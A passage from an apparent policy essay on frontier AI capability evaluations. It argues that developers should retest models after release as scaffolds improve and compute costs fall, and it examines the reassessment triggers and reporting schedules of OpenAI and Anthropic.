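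The argument about ordinary users applies to scores that describe the product. A developer can publish the low-budget score for customers and use the high-budget score from the same runs to decide on safeguards. The argument that few groups can afford large budgets is stronger, but it depends on the price. AISI's attempts cost $10 on average, which would stop very few attackers. The argument is more convincing at $50,000 per attempt, though it weakens as prices fall.

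### Testing again after release

A developer that can't afford a very large budget before release can test again later, when scaffolds have improved and compute is cheaper. OpenAI says it tracks changes in elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". If earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, it also reapplies its framework when it changes how people can use an existing model, for example by adding significant features or releasing the weights. Whether a company counts a new mode as such a change can matter a lot, as the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think showed.

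These triggers mostly concern the developer's own actions. If an outside programmer publishes a scaffold that doubles the model's score, OpenAI hasn't deployed anything new and has set no deadline for retesting the model. OpenAI also ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model distilled from one it found to be below the High level, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. If the original model was rated below High only because it was tested with too little compute, the mistake carries over to the distilled model.

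Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the same money buys 1.5 to 3.2 times as much by the next report. For a model whose score rises by 17.9 points per tenfold increase in budget, that would add about 3 to 9 points. A model that scored 12% at release could reach a 20% threshold before the next report. As noted earlier, costs probably fall more slowly for a fixed model, but this calculation also leaves out better scaffolds, which could raise the score.

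A fixed date would cover both kinds of change. In 2024 Anthropic had a similar rule, which required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. A developer could also name a trigger in its release report, such as a new scaffold that raises the score by 5 points, or a price drop that lets an attacker afford to reach the threshold. The calculation of m above gives the budget to watch for.

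Testing a model again helps only if the developer can still act on the result. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it. Once the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs to do its high-budget testing, including tests of fine-tuned versions, before release.
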